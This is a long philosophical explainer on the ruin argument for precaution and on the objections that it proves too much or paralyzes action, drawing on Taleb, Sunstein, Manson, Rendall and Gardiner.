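# Objections that precaution against ruin proves too much or paralyzes action

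## What is the ruin argument for precaution, and what do its critics say?

The ruin argument is about risks that a whole society runs at once. Under it, people should refuse any action that could end in ruin, however small the chance and however large the benefits. Ruin means a loss from which the affected system can never recover, most plainly human extinction. The argument belongs to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that has been part of environmental policy since the 1970s. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) state the argument most fully in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*.

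The word "ruin" comes from probability theory and insurance, where the standard example is a gambler. If he sits down with $1,000 and loses $900, he might still win the money back. Once he loses the last $100, he has to leave the table and has no chance to recover. Mathematicians call a point like this an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stops there permanently. Extinction is an absorbing barrier for a species, but most misfortunes, including very large ones, are recoverable.

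### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective measures against serious harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. People often sum it up as "better safe than sorry". Regret over earlier hazards partly motivated it. Proof of the link between asbestos and lung disease, for example, often came too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. German officials built their environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. By the time the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the idea in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), variations on it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents.

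An often-quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Delegates to a conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted the declaration on 14 June 1992, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December, according to a procedural history of the same title (United Nations, 2012).

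The Rio wording requires very little. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a company could run a risky operation with no precautions and still comply, so long as it did not offer scientific uncertainty as its excuse. Sunstein counts Rio among the weak versions of the principle, which he thinks no reasonable person could object to. He allows that they are still useful, citing a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no economically costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

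Strong versions go further. In 1998 around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a statement calling for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment. They left out Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible damage. They also placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, who therefore loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The strongest version, which the legal scholar Richard Stewart labels prohibitory, bans any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its proponents can show that it presents no appreciable risk.

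How strict such a rule is depends on what counts as showing safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent has to prove safety up to some threshold, and people can argue about where that threshold should be. Some critics have taken the reversed burden to require absolute proof of safety, which would halt all progress, but the encyclopedia treats this reading as a misconception. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the reversal partly because it would make companies research the dangers of their products. If products are instead presumed safe until someone proves otherwise, a company may prefer not to learn about those dangers.

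According to Turner and Hartzell's summary, the philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle has a part describing the damage, a part describing how much people know about its causes, and a remedy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, uses nearly the same parts and calls them the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the recommended precaution. When a threat meets both conditions, the principle prescribes the precaution.

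Steel gives two examples that show how much a precautionary rule's effect depends on the evidence it requires and the remedy it prescribes. One rule bans an activity if it might lead to irreversible harm. The other requires some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to irreversible harm, and even then only calls for replacing it with something else if that is feasible. The first rule would stop many activities that the second would allow.

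### The argument from ruin, step by step

Taleb, known for his books about rare and extreme events, wrote the 2014 paper with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems. In terms of the three-part form, only ruin on a global scale meets their harm condition, but a suspected risk is enough to meet their knowledge condition. The precaution they recommend is to avoid the action unless science can establish its safety with near-certainty.

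Their reasoning starts from repetition. Imagine a proposal with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin. Taken alone it may look like a reasonable gamble, but whatever made it reasonable will make the next gamble at the same odds reasonable too, and the one after that. If the chance of ruin on each occasion is *p*, the chance of coming through one occasion is 1 − *p*, and the chance of coming through *n* independent occasions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of ruin somewhere along the way is whatever remains:

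1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1/10,000, it grows like this:

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 9.5% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 46,000 | about 99% |

Ten thousand exposures, each with a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, do not make ruin certain, because some of the probability falls on histories in which ruin would have struck more than once. But the total chance of ruin approaches 100% as the exposures continue, and a smaller *p* only delays this. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though it were bound to happen. The formula assumes that the exposures are independent and that *p* never falls.

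The next step concerns the size of the harm and uses the idea of expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Sunstein mentions a risk of one in 100,000 that 100,000 people will die, which is an expected loss of one life. Cost-benefit analysis extends this method to gains and losses of every kind, usually by putting a money value on each, and selects the option with the best total. A small chance of a terrible outcome can count heavily in the total, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh it.

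Taleb and colleagues argue that weighing expected harms against expected gains fails when the harm is ruin. They measure harm as the level of destruction added up over the time it lasts. A forest that burns down and takes eighty years to grow back is a large but finite loss by this measure. They count permanent destruction as infinite because the total never stops growing. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, and they hold that the possible gains are always finite. On their account, a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin is therefore exactly as bad as an even chance, and no benefit can make up for either.

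They have another reason for refusing to put a finite figure on ruin. Destroying all of humanity, they write, is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the survivors of the smaller disaster still have a future. They think the harm grows without bound as the destruction approaches 100%. Estimating the probability of ruin at zero doesn't help, because any chance that the estimate is wrong also gets multiplied by an infinite harm.

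So they set cost-benefit analysis aside only where ruin is possible, and there they want caution to settle the matter. They accept cost-benefit analysis where harm is local and past data give a fair idea of the odds. Caution can still matter in those cases, but as one consideration to balance against others. They mention the early case against cigarettes, which people could make long before the evidence was conclusive.

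Regulators ordinarily learn from experience by running trials, counting accidents and tightening the rules after a disaster. This works only if someone survives to tighten them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of artificial intelligence, likewise notes that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterward. Taleb and colleagues infer that, where ruin is possible, a clean record proves little and the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the action. They also treat doubt about the science as a reason for caution. For instance, they argue that someone who distrusts climate models should want a more precautionary climate policy, since less reliable models leave more room for an extreme outcome.

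### Where the principle is supposed to stop

The paper calls its version "non-naive" and insists that it applies in few cases. Much of the paper defines those cases by how far a harm can spread and how extreme its worst outcomes can be.

Taleb and colleagues distinguish local harm, which stays contained, from systemic harm, which spreads through a whole system. A reactor meltdown can be a calamity for the surrounding region, but they think the damage from small amounts of nuclear power would stay regional, so they leave decisions about it to careful cost-benefit analysis. They consider the risk from genetically modified crops systemic because the plants can cross-breed with wild relatives and spread beyond recall. They believe scientists can often tell whether a risk is local or systemic by studying how the parts of the system connect, even when nobody can foresee the particular harm.

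The other test concerns the tails of a probability distribution, the stretches at either end where the extreme outcomes lie. Human weight has thin tails. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so no single person makes much difference to the total weight of a large crowd. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Harm with thin tails builds up from a great many events, none of them decisive, whereas one extreme event can outweigh all the others combined when the tails are fat. Years of mild data may contain no sign of such an event.

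The two tests are connected. Many small, independent effects tend to average out, so their total has thin tails. When the parts are linked, a failure in one can set off failures in others. The authors' example is the 2008 financial crash. Banks had grown more dependent on one another over the preceding decades, yet the figures from the 1980s onward looked so stable that economists spoke of a "great moderation", and people who relied on those figures were badly misled. The authors argue that nature has mostly avoided such cascades on the largest scale because oceans, mountains and deserts stop local disturbances from spreading. Life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so they are willing to treat the chance of ruin from that sort of change as practically zero.

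Crossing the two tests gives a table with four quadrants:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I. Safe | II. Safe, but with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | III. Safe, but with rigorous risk management | IV. The precautionary principle applies |

In the second quadrant, effects spread through the whole system, but no single one is large enough to dominate. In the third, one event may dwarf everything before it, but the harm is contained before it can take down the whole system. Only in the fourth can one event be both extreme and unconfined, and under the ruin argument, people should avoid such risks at all costs. The resulting rule, ruin-specific precaution, applies only where harm could be irreversible and spread through the whole system. It leaves all other risks to ordinary management.

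### The objections

Critics raise three main objections to this kind of reasoning. The first is that it proves too much, because if a small chance of ruin is enough to reject an action whatever its benefits, we would have to reject almost any new technology, including many that nobody wants to give up. The second is paralysis. Sunstein argues against strong precautionary rules in general that regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. The third is fanaticism, because once a loss counts as infinite, even a tiny probability of it will outweigh every ordinary good and determine every decision.

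## Does the argument condemn almost every new technology?

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would equally support conclusions nobody accepts. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone telling an atheist that he ought to believe in God because nobody can disprove God's existence. The atheist can answer that nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence either. This shows that the reasoning is bad, though it doesn't show anything about God.

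Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, discusses a much older case, Anselm's argument for the existence of God. Anselm argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, and that a God who did not exist would not be the greatest, so God must exist. His critic Gaunilo copied the argument with a perfect island in God's place. Nobody believes in the perfect island, so the argument must have a false premise or an invalid step. Mizrahi adds a milder reading, on which Anselm's argument gives its conclusion some support but can't settle the matter, because the copy supports an implausible conclusion equally well.

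The objection is quick to make and easy to get wrong because the critic never has to say which step of the argument is faulty. Readers of the Slate Star Codex post pointed out in the comments that the objection depends on an analogy, and the parallel argument has to match the original in the respects that matter. It also works only against people who reject the parallel argument's conclusion, so a believer in Bigfoot can accept a parallel argument that Bigfoot exists.

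Here is the ruin argument in a form that a critic can copy:

1. This action has some chance, above zero, of causing ruin.
2. No benefit can make up for any chance of ruin.
3. So nobody should take this action.

Step 2 applies to every action alike. The critic therefore only has to show that step 1 is true of technologies that everyone accepts.

### A disaster story for every invention

Almost any new technology seems to carry some conceivable risk of ruin. Radio signals might attract hostile aliens. A new antibiotic might breed a bacterium that nobody can treat. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog recalled that people once sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole and destroyed the Earth. These stories range from unlikely to silly, but nobody can show that their probability is exactly zero. Taleb and colleagues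 hold that an estimate of zero is no protection if the estimate could be wrong, which, taken literally, makes step 1 true of nearly everything.

The inventor could in principle escape by proving the technology safe. But Taleb and colleagues also argue that controlled experiments can't reveal everything a complex system might do, and that a harmless track record counts as evidence for the safety of a system-wide change only if it is very long. A new technology has no track record, and can get one only through use. Rupert Read, one of the paper's authors, comes close to admitting the problem in *Risky Business*, a popular defense written with David Burnham. They say it is unclear how anyone could safely run long-term studies of modified crops outside the laboratory, though only such studies could demonstrate safety.

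Critics often make a looser version of this objection. *Over-precautionary tales*, a 2002 review in Prospect, gives examples from fire and the wheel to the car and the aeroplane, and concludes that hardly any action would be justified if people had to avoid everything that might conceivably cause harm. The reviewer adds that many surprises have been good, such as penicillin. This is a fair complaint against a rule like the Wingspread statement, which covers harm of any size. It doesn't apply to the ruin argument, because someone can accept that argument without believing that the wheel could have ended humanity.

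The physicist David Deutsch objects to the attitude behind precaution. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls it "blind pessimism", the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He grants that nobody seriously proposes this as a universal policy, but he thinks its assumptions influence people's planning. In *The Bright Side*, an excerpt from the book, he argues that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance of how to do it can prevent it. People fail because they "did not know enough, in time". On this view, slowing discovery leaves people less able to deal with whatever goes wrong next.

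Alan Forrester uses Deutsch's reasoning against the 2014 paper in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations. He argues that people's knowledge is full of errors, some of which could destroy civilization, and that the only remedy is to get faster at inventing and criticizing ideas.

Deutsch and Taleb start from similar ignorance about the future. Deutsch concludes that people need more discoveries, and Taleb that nobody should try a discovery on the whole planet at once. These positions are less opposed than they sound, since people have to survive an error to correct it, and Deutsch's words "in time" allow for that. Much of the remaining dispute is about the dangers of holding back, which belong to the paralysis objection. But Forrester says that an error that looks small may turn out to be large, which bears directly on the ruin argument.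 If he is right, it's hard to see how anyone could certify in advance that a technology's failures will stay local, and the whole defense of ruin-specific precaution depends on someone doing so.

### How the defenders reply

Taleb and colleagues answer several objections of this kind, usually by denying step 1. They say the everyday cases critics raise carry no risk of ruin.

The best known of these cases is crossing the road. The critic says nothing is totally safe, so a cautious person should stay at home. Taleb and colleagues reply that people reduce their exposure by looking before they cross. More importantly, a road death has a limited effect. It ends one life that would have ended eventually, and it doesn't cause other pedestrians to die. Others may learn from the mistake. Across a population, road deaths have thin tails. Taleb and colleagues call it an "inappropriate ego trip" to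 equate a risk to oneself with a risk to civilization. They think most progress has come from this sort of bounded trial and error.

Read and Burnham make the same point when they say that the worst outcome of crossing a road has a known upper limit. But they add that the principle implies people shouldn't cross blindfolded. That can't be right for a rule limited to ruin, because a blindfolded pedestrian endangers only himself and perhaps a few drivers.

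The reply works for crossing a road, which is a single act, but it is less convincing for a technology such as the car, which about a billion people use. Although each crash is local, the exhaust from all those cars has effects far beyond the places where they are driven.

Another objection is that precautionary reasoning would have us act as if the Loch Ness monster exists, since nobody has shown that it doesn't. Taleb and colleagues answer that its existence makes no difference to any decision they are discussing, and that even a real monster could harm only people in or near one Scottish lake. But the objection would be stronger if the critic chose a monster that could destroy the world.

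Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, considers a Giant Pumpkin that wreaks havoc on the Earth in revenge for some unknown slight. He calls such things "mad threats" and says the precautionary principle does not apply to them. He admits that telling mad threats from credible ones takes judgment, since no algorithm can do it. He cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument in *On Certainty* that doubt needs grounds, and that a person who tried to doubt everything would not get as far as doubting anything. In Read's view, knowing that the pumpkin is no threat is as basic as knowing that one has two hands, and we neither can nor need to prove it.

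Read is surely right about the pumpkin, but his answer in effect adds a test of credibility to step 1. The mathematics in the 2014 paper gives an infinite expected loss to any threat with a probability above zero, so he has to exclude absurd threats before anyone calculates the loss. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, defend precaution against a similar charge of absolutism by making such a test explicit. They would require a certain level of evidence, or use a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may ignore a risk. Read relies on good sense to decide which threats are credible, which is enough to dismiss the pumpkin but gives little help where sensible people disagree, as they do about modified crops.

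Another objection draws on the popular idea from chaos theory that a butterfly's wingbeat might lead to a distant storm. If so, perhaps even scratching one's nose could end life on Earth. Taleb and colleagues reply that this kind of chaos occurs in systems with only a few variables. The Earth has an enormous number of small-scale variables for every large-scale one, and a tiny disturbance can affect large events, if at all, only where particular conditions amplify it. They add that the planet has already survived trillions of small variations, though critics dispute this appeal to nature's track record.

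Proponents of the argument need to explain why the planet's survival counts as evidence when a technology's clean record does not. Defenders of genetically modified crops point out that potatoes, tomatoes and other New World species have been brought to the Old World since the sixteenth century without environmental disaster. Taleb and colleagues reply that farmers had developed these plants gradually, with time for harmful varieties to die out. They add that the record would prove little in any case, just as one player's survival doesn't show that Russian roulette is safe.

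The difference is sample size. Suppose a technology carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin each year. By the formula for repeated exposures, it has about a 99% chance of getting through a century unharmed, compared with 100% for a harmless technology, so a century without disaster does almost nothing to tell the two apart. The clean record would have to last about 30,000 years before the dangerous technology had only a 5% chance of producing it. Trillions of natural variations can provide enough evidence to detect a risk that small, but a few centuries of growing potatoes can't.

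The roulette reply is correct about evidence, but it makes the original objection harder to answer. Only a few very old technologies, such as fire, stone tools and clothing, have a 30,000-year record, so once someone classes a new invention as dangerous, no track record can reverse that within any period that matters. Whether the argument condemns almost every new technology therefore depends on the criteria for classing inventions as dangerous.

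### Sorting real technologies

The paper contains a few verdicts, which make it possible to check how the filter works.

| Technology | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy in small amounts | Passes, subject to careful cost-benefit analysis | Damage would stay regional |
| Nuclear energy in large amounts | Fails | It might carry an unseen systemic risk |
| Vaccination | Passes | It lacks systemic risk |
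| Antibiotics | Pass while their use stays local | No systemic risk at that scale |
| Genetically modified crops | Fail | They spread beyond recall and reach almost everyone's diet |

The filter does not stop every new technology, or even every one that has done serious harm. Taleb and colleagues list thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, and the painkiller Vioxx, which caused heart attacks, among the failures of medical experts, but they still count the risks as local. Ordinary drug regulation is supposed to catch such products. A bridge, a kitchen appliance or a new surgical technique would pass for the same reason, since the harm it can do is limited. The argument exempts such technologies on principle, without any close judgment, so they don't support the charge that it proves too much.

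Cases where scale matters are harder. Taleb and colleagues don't say how much nuclear energy is too much, only that direct analysis should settle the question and that the threats must remain local. The world already runs more than 400 reactors, and the paper doesn't make clear whether that is a small amount or a large one. Read himself seems more wary of nuclear energy. He and Burnham say the principle can be used to stop "certainly GMOs and possibly nuclear power", and in his own paper he says similar reasoning applies to the nuclear industry, fossil fuels and banking.

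Antibiotics are an even harder case for the argument. They are acceptable under it on condition that their use stays local, but doctors all over the world prescribe them, and resistant bacteria cross borders with the people who carry them. Taleb and colleagues themselves list resistance in an appendix of unforeseen medical harms. Read literally, their condition is not met by antibiotics as people actually use them. A defender could answer that resistance, however deadly, would return humanity to the 1920s rather than wipe it out. That seems biologically right to me, but it is a judgment about how bad the worst case could get, and the same judgment might justify many other technologies.

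It is unclear whether a global vaccination campaign, which the paper does not discuss, would pass the filter. Suppose health services give one new vaccine to several billion people within two years. A hidden defect would not spread from person to person, so the campaign looks safe by the test of contagion. But part of the case against modified crops is that they reach everybody. Taleb and colleagues note that almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified in 2014, and that corn syrup, oil and starch are used throughout processed food. A defect in corn syrup wouldn't spread from person to person either. If reaching everybody is enough to make a risk systemic, the vaccine fails the filter too. Otherwise, the health half of the case against the crops fails, leaving only the ecological half, that the plants breed and nobody can recall them.

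The paper's criteria also conflict when applied to the internet. Taleb and colleagues argue that connection lets failures cascade and fattens the tails, and the internet's whole purpose is to connect things. Someone applying that test in 1990 could have plausibly warned that power grids, banks and hospitals might all fail together. Yet they mention the internet with approval, as a system that engineers built up through small changes and extensive real-world testing. They treat bottom-up growth as a sign of safety and interdependence as a sign of danger, but they give no rule for how to judge a technology that has plenty of both.

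### Who decides what is systemic?

Taleb and colleagues leave the decision to scientific analysis, but they are wary of specialists in the technology. They say a biologist has no special authority on the risk of ruin from modified crops, just as a carpenter who builds roulette wheels has none on the odds of the game.

Several readers of Gelman's blog thought the argument failed here. One replied that anyone who wants to know whether a real roulette wheel is fair should learn something about how it is built. Others complained that the paper never clearly defines "systemic" and offers no method for identifying systemic risks, so people who disagree have no way to settle the matter if expertise in the subject doesn't count. Another reader defended the paper, saying that specialist knowledge does count when people decide whether a case falls under the principle. That reading is more workable,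 but it returns much of the decision to the biologists.

Gelman is skeptical of arguments about the burden of proof, but he thinks the underlying distinction is real. Car crashes kill people more or less independently of one another, while an asteroid or a global war would kill them together, and he finds it reasonable to treat the two kinds of risk differently. Few critics would deny that. But the distinction is a matter of degree, and the rule draws a sharp line beyond which a technology's benefits no longer count, so the choice of where to draw it more or less decides the case.

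Taleb and colleagues present their rule as compatible with progress, but Read writes that a truly precautionary policy would seriously slow technological progress and constrain technology and capitalism more tightly than ever before. He wants very long closed testing for technologies that could spread by themselves, such as modified crops, and a slow, small-scale start for others that could do great harm once they are everywhere.

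Read's example of the latter is the refrigerator. Manufacturers cooled refrigerators with CFCs, which turned out to damage the ozone layer. If they had used bromine instead, Read argues, the damage would have come too fast for anyone to stop it, and civilization might have ended. A refrigerator's effects look local, so if he is right, a filter based on appearance would have missed a real danger. A filter strict enough to catch it would also have to catch any long-lived substance that people release in quantity, and a large part of modern industry releases such substances. Read would have accepted a longer wait for refrigerators. The charge of proving too much has little force against him, because he doesn't find the conclusion absurd.

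## What if both acting and holding back could end in ruin?

Waiting for a technology can also harm people. Without refrigerators, for example, more food spoils and makes people ill. A rule against taking risks must also apply to the risk of those illnesses, and Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle fails for this reason.

### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein's target is a principle that covers harm of any size. His argument runs like this:

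1. The principle requires strict regulation of anything that might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive.
2. Strict regulation might itself harm health, safety or the environment. So might mild regulation, and so might doing nothing.
3. The principle therefore forbids every option, including the regulation it requires.
4. A rule that forbids every option can't tell anyone what to do.

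The objection that both acting and holding back could end in ruin differs from the familiar complaint that precaution costs too much. Sunstein thinks the complaint about cost is incomplete, because a principle that impoverished everyone would break its own rule against causing harm. He writes in *Precautions & nature* (2008) that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

Step 2 needs the most support. Sunstein points out that regulation can take away something that was saving lives. Long testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for the good ones. Regulation can also push people toward something worse, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal.

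One of Sunstein's cases is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. This would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved between five and 112 lives annually, at $1.8 million to $40 million per life. A precautionary regulator seems bound to choose the lower limit. But Christine Todd Whitman, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency, said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies in the West and Midwest to close. Their customers dug private wells, and the well water was worse. A stricter limit could therefore leave some people drinking more arsenic. Because the precautionary principle forbids actions that might cause harm, Sunstein's argument only requires that the regulation might cause harm, not that it would do so on balance.

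According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein has attacked a straw man. Randall says Sunstein's argument assumes that any risk triggers the precautionary principle, and that the risks of acting and of holding back are usually about equal. But most versions of the principle apply only when the possible harm is severe, and the risks are often very unequal.

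Pointing out that the risks are unequal only helps a defender who is willing to compare them. A flat ban on risky options still rules out both options when one is a thousand times more dangerous than the other. Restricting the principle to severe harm works better, and restricting it to ruin works better still. Arsenic in private wells can poison a town but can't end humanity, so a rule about ruin doesn't forbid either limit on arsenic. Steel's later consistency requirement, that a principle must not advise against the precaution it recommends, is easy to meet in a case like this.

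### Manson's catastrophe principle

Restricting the precautionary principle to catastrophes doesn't answer an argument that Neil Manson had already made in 2002. His "catastrophe principle" bans any activity that might possibly cause a catastrophe, without requiring evidence that the catastrophe is likely. But the ban itself might possibly cause a catastrophe. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Manson's example. High greenhouse gas emissions might ruin the planet, but deep cuts might cause a worldwide depression. That might bring militarist governments to power, and they might start a nuclear war. Although this chain of events is far-fetched, the catastrophe principle gives no grounds for dismissing it.

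Manson modeled this objection on a standard reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and they would lose little by doing so. His critics answered that there might be other gods. In Turner and Hartzell's account of the reply, God might reward people who match their beliefs to the evidence and severely punish anyone who believed as a form of insurance. Once a rival god also offers an infinite reward, the wager no longer favors either belief. Pascal's wager raises a separate problem about tiny probabilities, which would remain even if there were only one possible god.

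Rendall shows the problem with assigning infinite values to ruin and its avoidance. Suppose the American government abandoned its climate commitments and burned as much fossil fuel as it could. This might cause runaway warming. It might also anger voters so much that they elected the country's first Green government, or prompt benevolent aliens to save the planet. These outcomes are improbable, but even a small chance of an infinite gain or loss has infinite expected value. So burning the fuel has both an infinite expected benefit and an infinite expected loss, and so does leaving it in the ground.

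Taleb and colleagues' 2014 paper on ruin has the same weakness, because it also counts ruin as an infinite loss. If acting and holding back both carry any chance of ruin, the calculation rates both as infinitely bad and gives no reason to prefer either. The paper avoids this only by treating the chance of ruin from ordinary natural variation as practically zero.

### Extinction in both rows

Some technologies could both cause extinction and prevent it. Advanced AI may be one, and Nick Bostrom has written about the harms of delaying it. Asteroid deflection is a simpler example. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. A more powerful version of this method might save humanity from a large asteroid. But the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

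| | A large asteroid is heading for Earth | Someone would misuse the technology | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build it** | Humanity survives | Extinction | Some money wasted |
| **Don't build it** | Extinction | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

Let *a* be the chance, over a century, of an impact that only this technology could prevent, and *m* the chance that misuse would cause one. For simplicity, assume the technology always works and the two dangers never arise together. The chance of extinction is then *m* if we build it and *a* if we don't. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the expected losses, *m* × ∞ and *a* × ∞, are the same. If it counts as a very large but finite loss, the better choice is the one with the smaller chance of extinction.

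An asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once every hundred million years, which is about a one-in-a-million chance per century. At that rate, building technology to deflect such asteroids makes people safer only if the chance of its misuse is below one in a million per century, which would be hard to promise for anything that governments and armies control.

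The estimate of *a* could be too high or too low. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none of them is due to hit in the next century, so the current risk is lower than the long-run average. But Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, thinks the overall risk of natural catastrophe may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. He disputes the argument that humanity's long survival shows such risks to be insignificant. Even Taleb and colleagues admit that nature has produced mass extinctions, though millions of years apart.

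A defender of the ruin argument has good reason to stop treating ruin as an infinite loss and compare the probabilities of ruin instead, because the argument from repetition already depends on them. If each exposure has a chance *p* of ruin, people will on average survive about 1/*p* exposures, so anyone who cares about survival should want a smaller *p*. But someone then has to estimate the probabilities, and Taleb and colleagues often doubt that anyone can.

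### Which catastrophes count?

Turner and Hartzell reply that Manson's catastrophe principle is only one version of precaution. It requires only that a catastrophe be possible, which is the weakest standard of knowledge. Under a version that required some evidence, we would not have to take every story of catastrophe seriously. But they see a difficulty with their own suggestion, which they call the threshold problem. The more evidence a principle requires, the less it applies where the science is uncertain, and scientific uncertainty was the reason for having the principle. They conclude that nobody can make it more precise without also making it less plausible.

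Most defenders of precaution against ruin accept some threshold for how plausible a threat must be. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds this requirement under several names in the literature. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Stephen Gardiner asks for "realistic outcomes".

Rendall offers a more useful test, which is whether a well-understood mechanism makes one course more dangerous than the other. He thinks there usually isn't one. Almost any action could end in disaster, but so could its opposite, and people have no more reason to fear one than the other. Climate change is different because both theory and observation indicate that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. Emissions cuts could lead to nuclear war only through a chain of political events, any of which might not happen.

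The possible disasters from acting and from holding back seem to cancel out when the only support for either is that someone can imagine it. Once there is evidence about how one of them would come about, and nothing comparable for the other, the choice should be based on that evidence.

Rendall considers an awkward case. Television broadcasts might conceivably attract aliens who would destroy the Earth, or aliens who would rescue it. The two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the decision whether to broadcast *The Simpsons* could in principle depend on a faint hunch about alien psychology. He admits that this sounds absurd but refuses to dismiss it. Requiring an actual mechanism would rule it out, since nobody knows anything about what such aliens would do.

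### Choosing the best worst case

Philosophers increasingly defend principles that apply only to catastrophes, as Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) note in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. Gardiner (2006) built the best-known version on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is a poor rule for everyday use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that pays either 7 or 6 with one that pays either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst payoff is 6 rather than 5. But if the higher payoff in each option has a 99% chance, the first pays 6.99 on average and the second pays 14.9.

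Gardiner therefore restricts it, using conditions he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls. People should use maximin only when:

- they can't know the probabilities, or can know them only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

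Buying insurance is his everyday example. The premium is a small, certain loss, and it prevents one that the buyer couldn't bear.

The conditions handle Sunstein's cases well because they exclude both ordinary and fanciful risks. They don't help with the asteroid table, where the worst outcome is extinction whether or not the technology is built. Maximin rates the two options as equal, and neither guarantees an acceptable minimum. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply, which is the only reason it avoids contradicting itself in this case.

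Even when maximin does give an answer, the answer may not be the one people expect from a precautionary rule. The encyclopedia describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the iron would work. With the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, the outcomes are:

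| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people should do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding iron is −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best that people could have achieved in the same circumstances. The greatest possible regret is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so under this rule they should add it. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that people give up. Neither rule settles the asteroid case, where building and not building could each lead to the greatest possible regret.

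The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that the worst cases of acting and not acting on climate change are far from equal. Unnecessary precautions would waste money, whereas failing to take necessary ones may make survival itself difficult. But this assumes that precautions could do nothing worse than waste money. *Pascal and decision theory* (2003), a chapter in a volume edited by Nicholas Hammond, supposes that there are two plausible models, one in which fossil fuels lead to extinction and one in which cutting their use leads to economic collapse, nuclear war and extinction. If both models were plausible, McKinnon's asymmetry would disappear. Her argument therefore depends on something like Rendall's judgment that the evidence for the two dangers is very different.

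### Paying to keep options open

Sunstein himself later defended a limited form of precaution for the worst risks, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Where regulators can estimate probabilities, they should weigh them along with the size of the harm. Where they can't, he thinks it may be sensible to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the policy that eliminates the worst one. They should still look for the cheapest effective measures, and they should not avert one catastrophe in a way that risks another. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on the book, agrees that his criticism of the precautionary principle has merit but recommends recasting the principle so that it survives.

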